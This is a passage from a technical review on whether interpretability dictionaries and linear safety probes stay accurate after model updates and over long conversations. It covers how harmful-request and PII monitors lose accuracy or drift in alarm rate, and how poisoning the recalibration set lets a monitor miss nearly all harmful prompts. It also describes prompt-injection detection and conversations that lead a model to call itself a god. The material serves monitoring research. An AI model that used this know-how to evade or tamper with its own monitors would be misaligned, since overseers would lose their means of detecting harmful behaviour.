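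Even within one set-up, which dictionary does better can depend on the metric. On the residual stream, the retrained dictionary explained more variance, but the frozen one preserved the model's predictions better. Replacing the activations with the frozen dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss from 3.125 to 3.234, compared with 3.297 for the retrained one. The ranking also differed between two scores for absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. The frozen dictionary did better on the score that includes partial absorption (0.106 against 0.355, where lower is better) and worse on the one that counts only complete absorption (0.102 against 0.001). Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary for pruned models, but the complete-absorption scores could be a reason to retrain for someone who needs a general latent to fire on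 every one of its cases.

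## Experiments with frozen activation probes

Measures of an old dictionary's accuracy can disagree because nobody knows the correct output for most of its latents. A probe is easier to judge because its examples have known labels. It turns an activation h into a single score:

s(h) = w·h + b

The probe's score depends only on the component of the activation h along the weight vector w, so an update that moves activations at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. After an update, researchers can run the same labelled examples through the new model and count the probe's mistakes. Computing each SAE latent also starts with a weighted sum of activations, so frozen probes give indirect evidence about frozen dictionaries.

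Most probe studies report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Duan's benchmark

In the broadest test, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Duan trained probes on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of both models. Four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, at six layers. Duan trained each probe five times on different samples of the training data.

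Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The other seven involved fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. Duan used three adapters (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information), the same three merged into the model's weights, and a safety adapter on a quantized model (QLoRA). Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations, or cells, because three quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

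After quantization, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cells, and no probe dropped below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable monitor. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the LoRA cells, 43% of the merged cells and 54% of the QLoRA cells. In each of these three groups, 13.75% of cells ended below 0.70. The monitors also differed greatly:

| Monitor | Median AUC before update | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
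|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include quantization, which accounts for a third of the cells but produced only 16 large falls across all four monitors. At least 82% of the personal-information cells must therefore have had a large fall after fine-tuning. The personal-information monitor was also the weakest at the start, so a smaller fall was enough to bring it to 0.70.

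Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning can easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to handle personal information differently. But training a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it, since the refusal probes stayed fairly stable after safety training.

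Many of the 2,520 cells are not independent. The cells in each group of five differ only in the sample used to train the probe, and merging an adapter barely changed which cells failed. The fine-tuning results come mainly from four adapters on each of two models. However, Duan trained the safety adapter three times from different random starts, and the median AUC changes differed by at most 0.024, so one unlucky training run is unlikely to explain its results.

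Some of the failures were predictable. Duan trained a model to rank the cells by expected loss, using only information available before the update was tested. For a type of update it had never seen, the ranking model's rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. Its advantage was small on an unfamiliar language model (0.67 against 0.64). A developer could use such a ranking to choose which monitors to check first.

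### Realignment without labels

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the information was lost or had only moved. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so a linear classifier could still read most of the information.

New probes require labelled examples, so Duan also tried to repair the old ones without any. Let φ(x) be the original model's activation for an input x, φ′(x) the updated model's, and h the frozen probe. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map A that carries φ′(x) back towards φ(x). The repaired monitor calculates

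h(Aφ′(x))

Each map was specific to one combination of model, update and layer, and was used for all four monitors. Duan tested the maps on 216 cells, of which 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111.

Two controls replaced the fitted map, one with a random rotation and the other with a map fitted after shuffling which old and new activations were paired. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each input's old and new activations. The prompts used for fitting were separate from those used for testing.

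A repair counted as successful under a fairly generous definition: it had to recover at least half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC back above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired at 0.85. Typical results were much better than this minimum. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmful-request probes also returned to their original level.

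Duan lists several limits. The study covers only two models, and its monitors are incomplete measures of safety in deployment. The high-stakes examples are synthetic, and three of the quantization methods were tested only on Qwen. The study also measures where probes fail without identifying which directions moved. Fitting A requires the old model or its saved activations, which is a practical limit for a model that learns continuously.

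A later comparison found realignment less reliable. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous paper summarised by Shire and Kim (2026) in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested realignment on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B across successive stages of post-training. Realignment closed much of the gap between old and retrained probes, but the realigned probe sometimes performed worse than the retrained probe, or even worse than the old probe without realignment.

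### Why other probes survived

Other researchers found much smaller losses after larger updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a version fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

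The updates rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°. On a test set of prompts with alarming words but harmless meanings, the frozen probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If rotation by an angle θ were the only thing reducing the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of that separation. For the reasoning models, that fraction would be 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. The angle did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked, because the direction can rotate into a part of the space where prompts barely differ.

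The contrast with Duan may be due to the position at which the probe reads activations. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan used only the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared such positions using probes for a text's authorship. At positions within the text, probes trained before post-training lost little accuracy afterwards. They transferred only partially to the position where the answer forms, and hardly at all for one model.

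Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo-2 are consistent with this. When their probe averaged over the user's message, its AUC hardly changed between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version. When it read only the last position, its AUC fell by nearly 0.05. They chose the layer and other settings again for the second test, so position may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

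A probe can also keep working after an update because it detects something simpler than its label implies. Tsatsos compared his probes with classifiers given only the prompt text. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on the main test set, but as little as 0.03 higher for one model on an independent set. On that second set, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. If a probe partly detects alarming vocabulary, its AUC may stay steady after an update because the model still represents that vocabulary. A steady AUC therefore can't confirm that the probe detects harmful requests.

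### A good ranking with the wrong alarm rate

AUC measures only the order of the scores, but a deployed monitor needs a threshold. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1, whether benign or harmful, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags about 9% of benign prompts.

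Shire and Kim found this failure in real updates. They set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then froze both the probe and the threshold across 16 updates between public models. They tested two of these updates on a second dataset as well, making 18 tests in total. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so Duan's criteria would not have classed any of the probes as stale.

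False alarms on benign prompts rose most when Mistral-7B became an instruction-following model, from 1.0% to 15.1%, although AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of the instruction-following model, detection of harmful prompts dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A monitor can thus become useless by raising too many alarms or too few, even while its AUC stays high.

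In a first group of updates, which started from base models, 8 of 9 tests failed, compared with 3 of 9 in a second group, which mostly started from models already trained to follow instructions. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not be the only cause. But in OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning multiplied the false-alarm rate by almost six, while the two later stages of post-training each changed it by about 5%. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also found the largest change at the supervised stage of OLMo-2, where the accuracy of newly fitted probes rose from 0.79 to 0.95 and then levelled off.

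Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps on each of three datasets, and in every case the alarm rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps. At the worst layer, the rate after those 25 steps was 21 times its target with one safety dataset and 1.6 times with general instructions. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results are still a reason not to assume that the first few steps are harmless for a model that learns in small increments.

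The false-alarm rate is easy to correct. Shire and Kim kept 1,000 benign prompts, ran them through the updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the first group of updates, this brought the rate on other prompts to within 2% of its target. Moving the threshold did not always restore detection, which for the Mistral update ended at 35%, below the original 40%. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. If an attacker added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, those ten became the 1% that the new threshold flagged, and it missed more than 98% of harmful prompts.

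Realignment corrected the false-alarm rate less dependably. Duan did not specify how A was fitted, so Shire and Kim tried two methods on 27 cases (18 covering the public updates and 9 of their own fine-tuning runs). The rate remained more than 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 cases with a regularised linear map, and in 13 with a pure rotation. AUC had barely fallen in these cases, so they don't contradict Duan's repairs, but they show that a realigned probe still needs its threshold checked.

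### Probes designed to last

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the need for a fitted map. They choose a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angles to the activations of those anchors:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

The probe reads this list instead of the activation itself. The angles stay the same if all activations rotate together or change length, but they can still change if features move separately. The main version joins the activations from all layers before calculating the angles, which also removes the need to choose a layer. After an update, the developer only has to run the anchors, typically 300 to 600 inputs, through the new model.

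The method even works to some extent across unrelated models. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original AUC's margin over chance, but some did much worse. For example, on questions designed to attract false answers, average AUC fell from 0.89 on the original model to 0.73 on others. Bakker and Louizos also report that these probes withstand model updates better than ordinary ones. According to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes in that comparison lost an average of 0.05 to 0.10 AUC after LoRA training on only 256 or 512 examples.

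Another option is to train the probe on the base model, before any post-training. *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper submitted in October 2026, argues that these probes hold up best under post-training and fine-tuning. According to Shire and Kim, the study trained probes on different versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and tested each on the other versions. The probes' ranking of examples held up, but thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate no longer gave that rate, and they were further off when the update started from the base model. A probe trained on the base model may therefore keep the most accurate ranking but still need its threshold reset.

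The probe may be durable because post-training mostly reuses what the base model already represents, so a probe fitted to the base relies on structure that all of its descendants share. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction carried over well from base to post-trained models, but the refusal direction did not. If post-training teaches a behaviour, the base model may represent it quite differently, or hardly at all.

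### From one probe to thousands of latents

Duan's map was not fitted to any particular monitor, so it could also be placed in front of a dictionary. The repaired encoder would be

z = ReLU(UAφ′(x) + b)

where U and b come from the frozen SAE. If A reverses a movement that all features share, it helps every latent at once, including those nobody has tested. The decoder would still return activations in the old model's coordinates. To use it for changing the updated model's behaviour, researchers would need a second map in the other direction.

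The map is less certain to work equally well for all latents. A map fitted to reduce the average error gives little weight to rare features, just as FVU does, and a fitting set of 10,000 tokens would contain about one example of a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000. Results from four monitors for fairly broad properties provide little evidence about such features. A probe can also combine several features that indicate the same thing, so losing one may barely matter, whereas a latent usually has to distinguish one feature from its neighbours.

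Thresholds are a greater problem for a dictionary than for a probe, because a shift that preserves the ranking of scores can still switch a latent on or off. Rare latents are especially sensitive. Suppose, for illustration, that scores follow a normal distribution and an update raises them all by half a standard deviation. An alarm that used to fire on 1% of inputs would fire 3.4 times as often, but a latent that used to fire on one token in 10,000 would fire 6.4 times as often. The scores of real latents are unlikely to be normal, so the exact figures would differ. Frozen SAEs show changes of this general kind. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) argues that a base model's features stay relevant after chat training, but that the distribution of their activations changes.

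Researchers can check some of this without labels by running stored text through the old and new models and comparing how often each latent fires and on which tokens. If a latent's output is nearly the same, it probably still works on that text. If the output has changed, the dictionary may be stale or the model may represent something different, and researchers have to find out which. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 160 latents even if nothing had changed.

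Checking the labels takes more work, since confirming each of those 16,384 labels on 100 examples would require about 1.6 million judgements. Duan tested each monitor on no more than about 300 examples. Language models could make the judgements more cheaply, but their mistakes would add to the uncertainty. Sampling a few hundred latents would give a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but would not identify which of the unsampled latents had failed. Duan's rates can't replace such a sample because they varied sevenfold between just four properties.

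### Whether a dictionary is worth maintaining

For a known risk, a probe is usually the better choice because it needs only a modest set of labelled examples and adds little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected attempts to bypass a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. A probe retrained on an updated model can even outperform the original. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, whatever the number of labels.

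Dictionaries have also done worse than linear probes in direct comparisons. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Classifiers that used SAE latents generalised less well. An SAE trained on chat data closed about half of the gap, so a mismatch between dictionary and data explained only part of it. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. If a new dictionary is less accurate than a probe at some task, keeping the dictionary up to date won't make it the better tool for that task.

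The main reply is that a probe can detect only a concept someone has already thought to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs perform poorly on known concepts, but argue that they are valuable for finding unknown ones. For example, OpenAI researchers found the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o without having to guess in advance that a feature for morally questionable characters was involved.

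Discovery is also less demanding than continuous monitoring. A dictionary that produces ten candidate explanations, three of them wrong, can still be useful if researchers test each one before relying on it. They could then train a probe for any property that passes and use the probe for routine monitoring. The dictionary would then not need a correct threshold and label for every latent after every update.

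But a frozen dictionary becomes less useful for discovery as it goes stale, because the newly learned features it lacks may be the ones users most need to find. The GPT-4o search succeeded because the base model already represented the persona and fine-tuning made it more active. A dictionary kept for discovery can therefore tolerate some inaccurate latents, but it still needs retraining or new latents to cover what the model has learned.

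## Meaning that shifts within a conversation while the weights stay fixed

A probe or dictionary can also give wrong readings when the model's weights have not changed. The activation at each token depends on the text before it, so the same question can produce different activations at the start and end of a conversation. In a model that learns during use, the text and the weights change together, so researchers measuring drift have to separate their effects.

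### Following factuality through a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of text alone, mainly on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They compiled yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question once with each answer and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then fit a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, and tested it on the other 10%.

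To follow this direction through a conversation, they calculated

margin = sum over all questions of [s(factual answer) − s(non-factual answer)]

where s is the regression's score. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −2 on the vacuum question, the question contributes 4. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2, and the probe has the two answers the wrong way round.

In three short exchanges, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model then gave two false answers. After that, the "factuality" direction scored false answers to held-out questions as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethical answers, found the same way, also reversed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the "factuality" direction might have tracked the expected answer, which is normally the true one.

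Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction on questions from both the ordinary and the opposite-day settings, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both. They used this more robust direction for longer conversations but did not test the ethics direction beyond opposite day.

One of the two longer conversations was a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed the text as if it had. At successive turns, they tested general questions and questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They counted "no" as the factual answer to that question.

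The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions became negative in both conversations. The paper shows the margins only in graphs, but it also reports how often the model itself answered correctly:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
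| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The correct answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

### Why some answers moved and others held

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. A conversation about chakras contains many clues to how the character being played would answer questions about chakras, but few to what it would say about sound in a vacuum. The opposite-day instruction applies to every question, and under it the representations of general facts reversed as well. Identity questions were meant to be independent of context, but they fit this pattern too, because a conversation in which the model claims to be a god bears directly on whether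 it is a language model.

Several controls support this explanation:

- **Authorship.** Gemma's representations changed in a similar way when it wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the effect doesn't depend on replaying another model's words.
- **Switching roles.** In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the factuality scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.
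- **Fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the sun caused very little change. A story about a language model becoming conscious caused more, but still much less than the conversations did.
- **Correction.** After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The topic margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not fully recover.

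The reversal appeared in every layer where factuality could be read reliably, starting about a third of the way through the network. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any earlier text, so the longer test had no reliable baseline.

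The general questions appear stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer for their probe. They tested general questions in several settings, including the conversations themselves, which favours layers where those questions stay stable. The ordering of the results was the same across layers, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. The study also used few conversations, and the mechanism behind the change is unknown.

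Text can also reorganise a model's representations without role play. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites earlier work by Park and colleagues in which models rearranged their representations of concepts to match a structure specified only in the context.

### Changed meaning or changed assessment

Suppose that "Yes, I experience qualia" now scores as factual. The direction's meaning may have changed, so that on this topic it indicates what suits the character rather than what is true. Or the direction may still indicate what the model represents as true, and the model's assessment of the claim may have changed. Either way, the score is a poor guide to the facts, but a new probe can help only if the direction's meaning has changed.

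The old probe still mostly worked on general questions asked in the same conversation. It would have failed on them if the factuality direction had rotated as a whole, so that explanation is ruled out, but the direction's meaning could still have changed for one topic only.

Refitting the probe inside the conversation is a stronger test if one probe is fitted to general and topic questions together. A probe fitted to topic questions alone could succeed by reversing the old direction, which wouldn't show whether the direction's meaning or the model's assessment had changed. If one direction correctly classifies held-out questions of both kinds, the facts are still present and the old direction has changed its meaning. If no such direction exists, the model's assessment has probably changed, although the facts could also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

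The opposite-day experiment comes close to this test. A direction that worked in both settings existed, so the first direction's reversal reflected a change in its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues do not report an equivalent refit for the longer conversations.

Another way to separate the readings is to change the activations. If only the assessment has changed, pushing activations along the direction should affect answers as before. Lampinen and colleagues tried this with a different direction, read just before the answer, which predicts whether the answer will be "yes". With no earlier text, the push made "yes" more likely. It had much the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. The meaning of this direction therefore seems to have changed only in the chakras conversation. The result doesn't settle what happened to the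 factuality direction, which they had fitted at another position.

A researcher can also check whether the model relies on the claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and tested statements that were accepted in those figures' time but are false today. The model adopted the right identity every time, yet a truth probe showed little change in how it represented the statements. This seems to conflict with the conversation study, but a role prompt may be closer to an explicit story than to a long conversation in which the model has already been making the claims.

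They also wrote false claims into the model's own replies, challenged them, and asked further questions whose answers depended on them. Across models fine-tuned in different ways, the results only partly matched the probe's. After ordinary role-play training, the probe score for the old beliefs rose by 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, and the model defended 14% of those beliefs. More intensive character training raised the score by only 0.12, but the model defended 62%. Persistent behaviour is therefore useful evidence that the model's assessment has changed, but it can't replace testing the representation.

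### A dictionary with a timescale for each latent

An ordinary SAE treats every token separately, so it has no explicit record that a topic or role has continued for many tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether such a record would be useful. Using ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, they found that the model's activation stayed aligned with a latent's decoder direction after the latent fired. On natural documents, some of this alignment remained 512 tokens later, but on sentences shuffled from different documents, it disappeared well before then.

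Their Persistent SAE gives each latent j a state that carries over from token to token:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the latent's ordinary output on token t, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h. Training adjusts the coefficient λⱼ, along with the encoder and decoder, within a range of 0 to 0.999. When λⱼ is near 0, the state follows the current token. When λⱼ is 0.9, 90% of the previous state carries over at each new token, so the effect of a single firing halves in about seven tokens.

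Most latents learned short timescales. The median λ was 0.125 for Pythia-160M and 0.338 for Pythia-12B, with 95th percentiles of 0.445 and 0.622. Across ten models, larger ones generally had higher medians (rank correlation 0.93). The distribution for Pythia-160M hardly depended on the starting values or the length of the training sequences.

In published examples from Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of a latent's effect that carries over from one token to the next ranges from about 0.000002, for a latent that fires on "In" at the start of a sentence, to 0.918, for one about cosmology. Even at 0.918, the effect of one firing halves in about eight tokens, so a topic can remain visible for longer only if the latent keeps firing.

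The added memory had little effect on reconstruction. On Gemma, the FVU was 0.27 for both the Persistent SAE and a comparable ordinary SAE. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.07 and 0.06, respectively. However, the Persistent SAE's decoder uses roughly 500 non-zero states per token, while the ordinary decoder uses about 20 latents. When both were limited to the 20 largest, the FVU on Gemma was 0.31 for the Persistent SAE and 0.28 for the ordinary one.

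The slow latents carried more information about the subject of a text. In a test on Gemma, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. With the slowest 0.5% of latents, about 82 of 16,384, the probe reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the same number of random latents from an ordinary SAE. With every latent, it reached 0.83. Averaging an existing SAE's outputs over time with λ = 0.9 gave 0.91 when the probe used all of them, but it ruined the reconstruction. This simpler method may be enough for someone who only needs to identify the subject.

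Luo and colleagues also tested how well probes detect prompt injection, in which text retrieved by an AI agent contains hidden instructions from an attacker. They replayed records of a Llama agent's work through Gemma-2-2B and kept only failed attacks, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the harmful action. They trained probes at the end of the untrusted text and applied them unchanged up to 350 tokens later. The signal from fast latents and ordinary SAEs was strongest at first but fell towards chance, while slow latents retained a clearer signal.

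Stored state alone probably doesn't explain this. A latent with λ = 0.99 would keep only 3% of its state after 350 tokens, so slow latents must mostly have fired again as the model's activations carried the earlier information forward. Luo and colleagues also suggest that both stored state and the model's activations contribute.

A Persistent SAE does not solve the problem in the conversation study. Its coefficients describe how long a signal lasts, but each decoder direction stays the same, and normally so does its label. If "factual" came to mean "suits the character" during a conversation, a slow latent could preserve the wrong reading for longer. The SAE's record of the topic might still help a user decide which readings to check.

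### Context as a change of weights

Reading text and changing weights can have exactly the same effect on a single token. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this for a transformer block, in which an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and a small network then processes the result. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. If W is the first weight matrix of the small network, the smallest weight change that reproduces the effect of the context is

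ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, so (W + ΔW)a equals W(a + δ), and everything after this step is the same in both cases. The matrix ΔW has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. For example, if W leaves every vector unchanged, with a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), then ΔW has a single non-zero entry, and W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), just as the context did.

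The result requires a to be non-zero. Real blocks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, also need a change to a bias vector. More importantly, ΔW depends on the token. In the example, the same ΔW has no effect on a token whose attention output is (0, 1), even if the context would have changed that token too. A single fixed update therefore generally can't reproduce a context's effect exactly for every token. The model never carries out this update, unlike models that rewrite their memories.

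Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence numerically in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. On the same kind of task, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning. They did not test whether this similarity holds for ordinary language.

For a dictionary placed after such a block, the equivalence means that we can't tell from one token's activation whether context or learning caused a change. The chakras conversation reduced accuracy on its topic from 77.8% to 0% while the weights stayed fixed. If the model had also been updating its weights, someone comparing only the start and end of the session would have attributed the whole drop to the updates.

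Separating the two effects requires running the same questions with the old weights and no conversation, with the old weights after the conversation, and with the updated weights after the same conversation. The difference between the first two runs is the effect of context, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the update. A fourth run, with the updated weights and no conversation, would show how much of the change remains.

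## Dictionaries for fast-weight memories

In a model with fast weights, the input text changes some of the weights as well as the activations. These changing weights are the model's memory, which is a matrix or a small network. Researchers can fit a dictionary to the activations or to the memory itself. How long either dictionary remains usable depends mostly on whether the memory returns to the same starting state for each new text.

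### How a memory learns as it reads

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), the paper that introduced test-time training (TTT) layers, treats memory as a learning problem. The fast weights form a small model inside the layer, and each token is a training example for it. Three slow matrices turn the token's activation into a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer stores the value under the key, and uses the query to look up what it has stored so far. Tandon and colleagues write the basic form as

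Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖g(kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − vₜ‖²

zₜ = g(qₜ; Wₜ)

Here g is the memory, W its fast weights, and η the step size. The first line is a gradient step that moves the memory's output for the key closer to the value. The second line reads the updated memory and passes the result zₜ to the rest of the network.

The simplest memory is a matrix S that responds to a key with Sᵀk. For this case, Zhang and colleagues show in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that one gradient step on half the squared error gives the delta rule:

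Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The bracket erases what the memory held under this key, the last term writes the new value, and βₜ sets the strength of both. Gated DeltaNet, a design found in the Qwen3.5 language models, adds a forget gate αₜ between 0 and 1 that fades the whole memory a little at each token. This is the gated delta rule:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

As a two-dimensional example, suppose α and β are 1 and the memory S starts at zero. The first token stores the value (2, 0) under the key (1, 0), so S has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns (2, 0). The next token stores (0, 3) under the same key. The matrix I − kkᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so multiplying it by S leaves only zeros, and the write then makes the first row (0, 3). The query (1, 0) now returns only the new value, (0, 3). Linear attention, an older design that adds values without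 erasing, would return (2, 3).

The replacement is complete only if β equals 1/‖k‖². With β at 0.5, the second write would leave (1, 1.5), a mixture of the old and new values. Overlapping keys also interfere with each other. If the second token had stored (0, 3) under the key (0.6, 0.8), that key would return (0, 3), but the original key would return (1.28, 1.8) instead of (2, 0).

*DeltaNet-PC* (Morrill and Zemel, 2026) derives a rule that disturbs earlier pairs as little as possible, using a second matrix that summarises past keys. With weak regularisation, a memory updated by this rule would store the overlapping pair and still return almost exactly (2, 0) for the original key. If the same key came twice with different values, the memory would return something near their average, (1, 1.5), instead of replacing the old value.

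In the example, the first row of S held one value after the first token and an unrelated one after the second. Individual entries of the matrix therefore have no lasting meaning to label, so a dictionary for the memory has to describe recurring patterns of keys and values.

### The effect of resetting the memory

Current designs usually reset the memory. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns the fast weights to a learned starting state between sequences and keeps the slow weights fixed during use. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) adds fast weights to existing models such as Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting one matrix in selected layers, and restores the original matrix after each sample.

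Under these conditions, the state of the memory after t tokens is a fixed function of the text:

Sₜ = F(x₁, …, xₜ; θ, S₀)

where θ stands for the slow weights and S₀ for the starting state. If neither changes, the same text always produces the same states and the same activations. Suppose we repeatedly pick a text from the usual mixture, pick a random position in it, and record the activation there. The recordings vary a great deal, but their overall distribution is the same in September as it was in March, even if the model has made millions of updates in between. An SAE fitted to a large sample from this distribution should therefore reconstruct new recordings as well in September as in March.

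The sample has to cover whole texts, not only their beginnings. Suppose that over a long text the fast weights gradually rotate the feature for French by 40°, in the same direction each time. A latent fitted at the start of texts would leave 41% of the squared length of the feature's activation unexplained at the end. A latent fitted across all positions could point to the middle of the range, at 20°, leaving at most 12% unexplained anywhere. If the feature turned in a different direction in every text, one latent could not cover it, and the dictionary might need many.

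Resets thus prevent a dictionary from becoming stale, but they don't make it accurate. A dictionary that describes the ends of long texts badly will still do so after a reset. Average FVU can hide this, especially if few texts in the sample are long, so users should measure FVU separately at different positions. A stable distribution doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct either, because a latent's meaning can depend on the preceding conversation, as it can in an ordinary transformer.

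*SPARE* (2026), a method for speeding up Gated DeltaNet, relies on a related regularity. It approximates the memory as

Sₜ ≈ CₜPᵀ

where the matrix P stays fixed and only the smaller matrix Cₜ changes from token to token. If this works well, a changing memory stays close to a fixed set of directions. But a set of directions that is good for compression needn't correspond to recognisable features, so *SPARE* offers only indirect support for a fixed dictionary.

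The argument fails if any of its conditions does:

- **The memory persists.** Its state then depends on everything the user has written since the last reset, and it may move into regions that no recording covered. A forget gate can limit this. With α at 0.99, a write keeps less than 0.01% of its strength after 1,000 tokens, so text from an earlier session would hardly matter. With α very close to 1, or no gate at all, it could matter for a long time.
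- **Texts are longer than those in the sample.** A dictionary fitted to texts of 1,000 tokens has no recordings from token 100,000, where the fast weights may have moved much further.
- **The slow weights change.** The same text then produces different keys and values, and the starting state may change too. The function F itself is different, and the old dictionary can fail in all the ways that fine-tuning experiments have shown.

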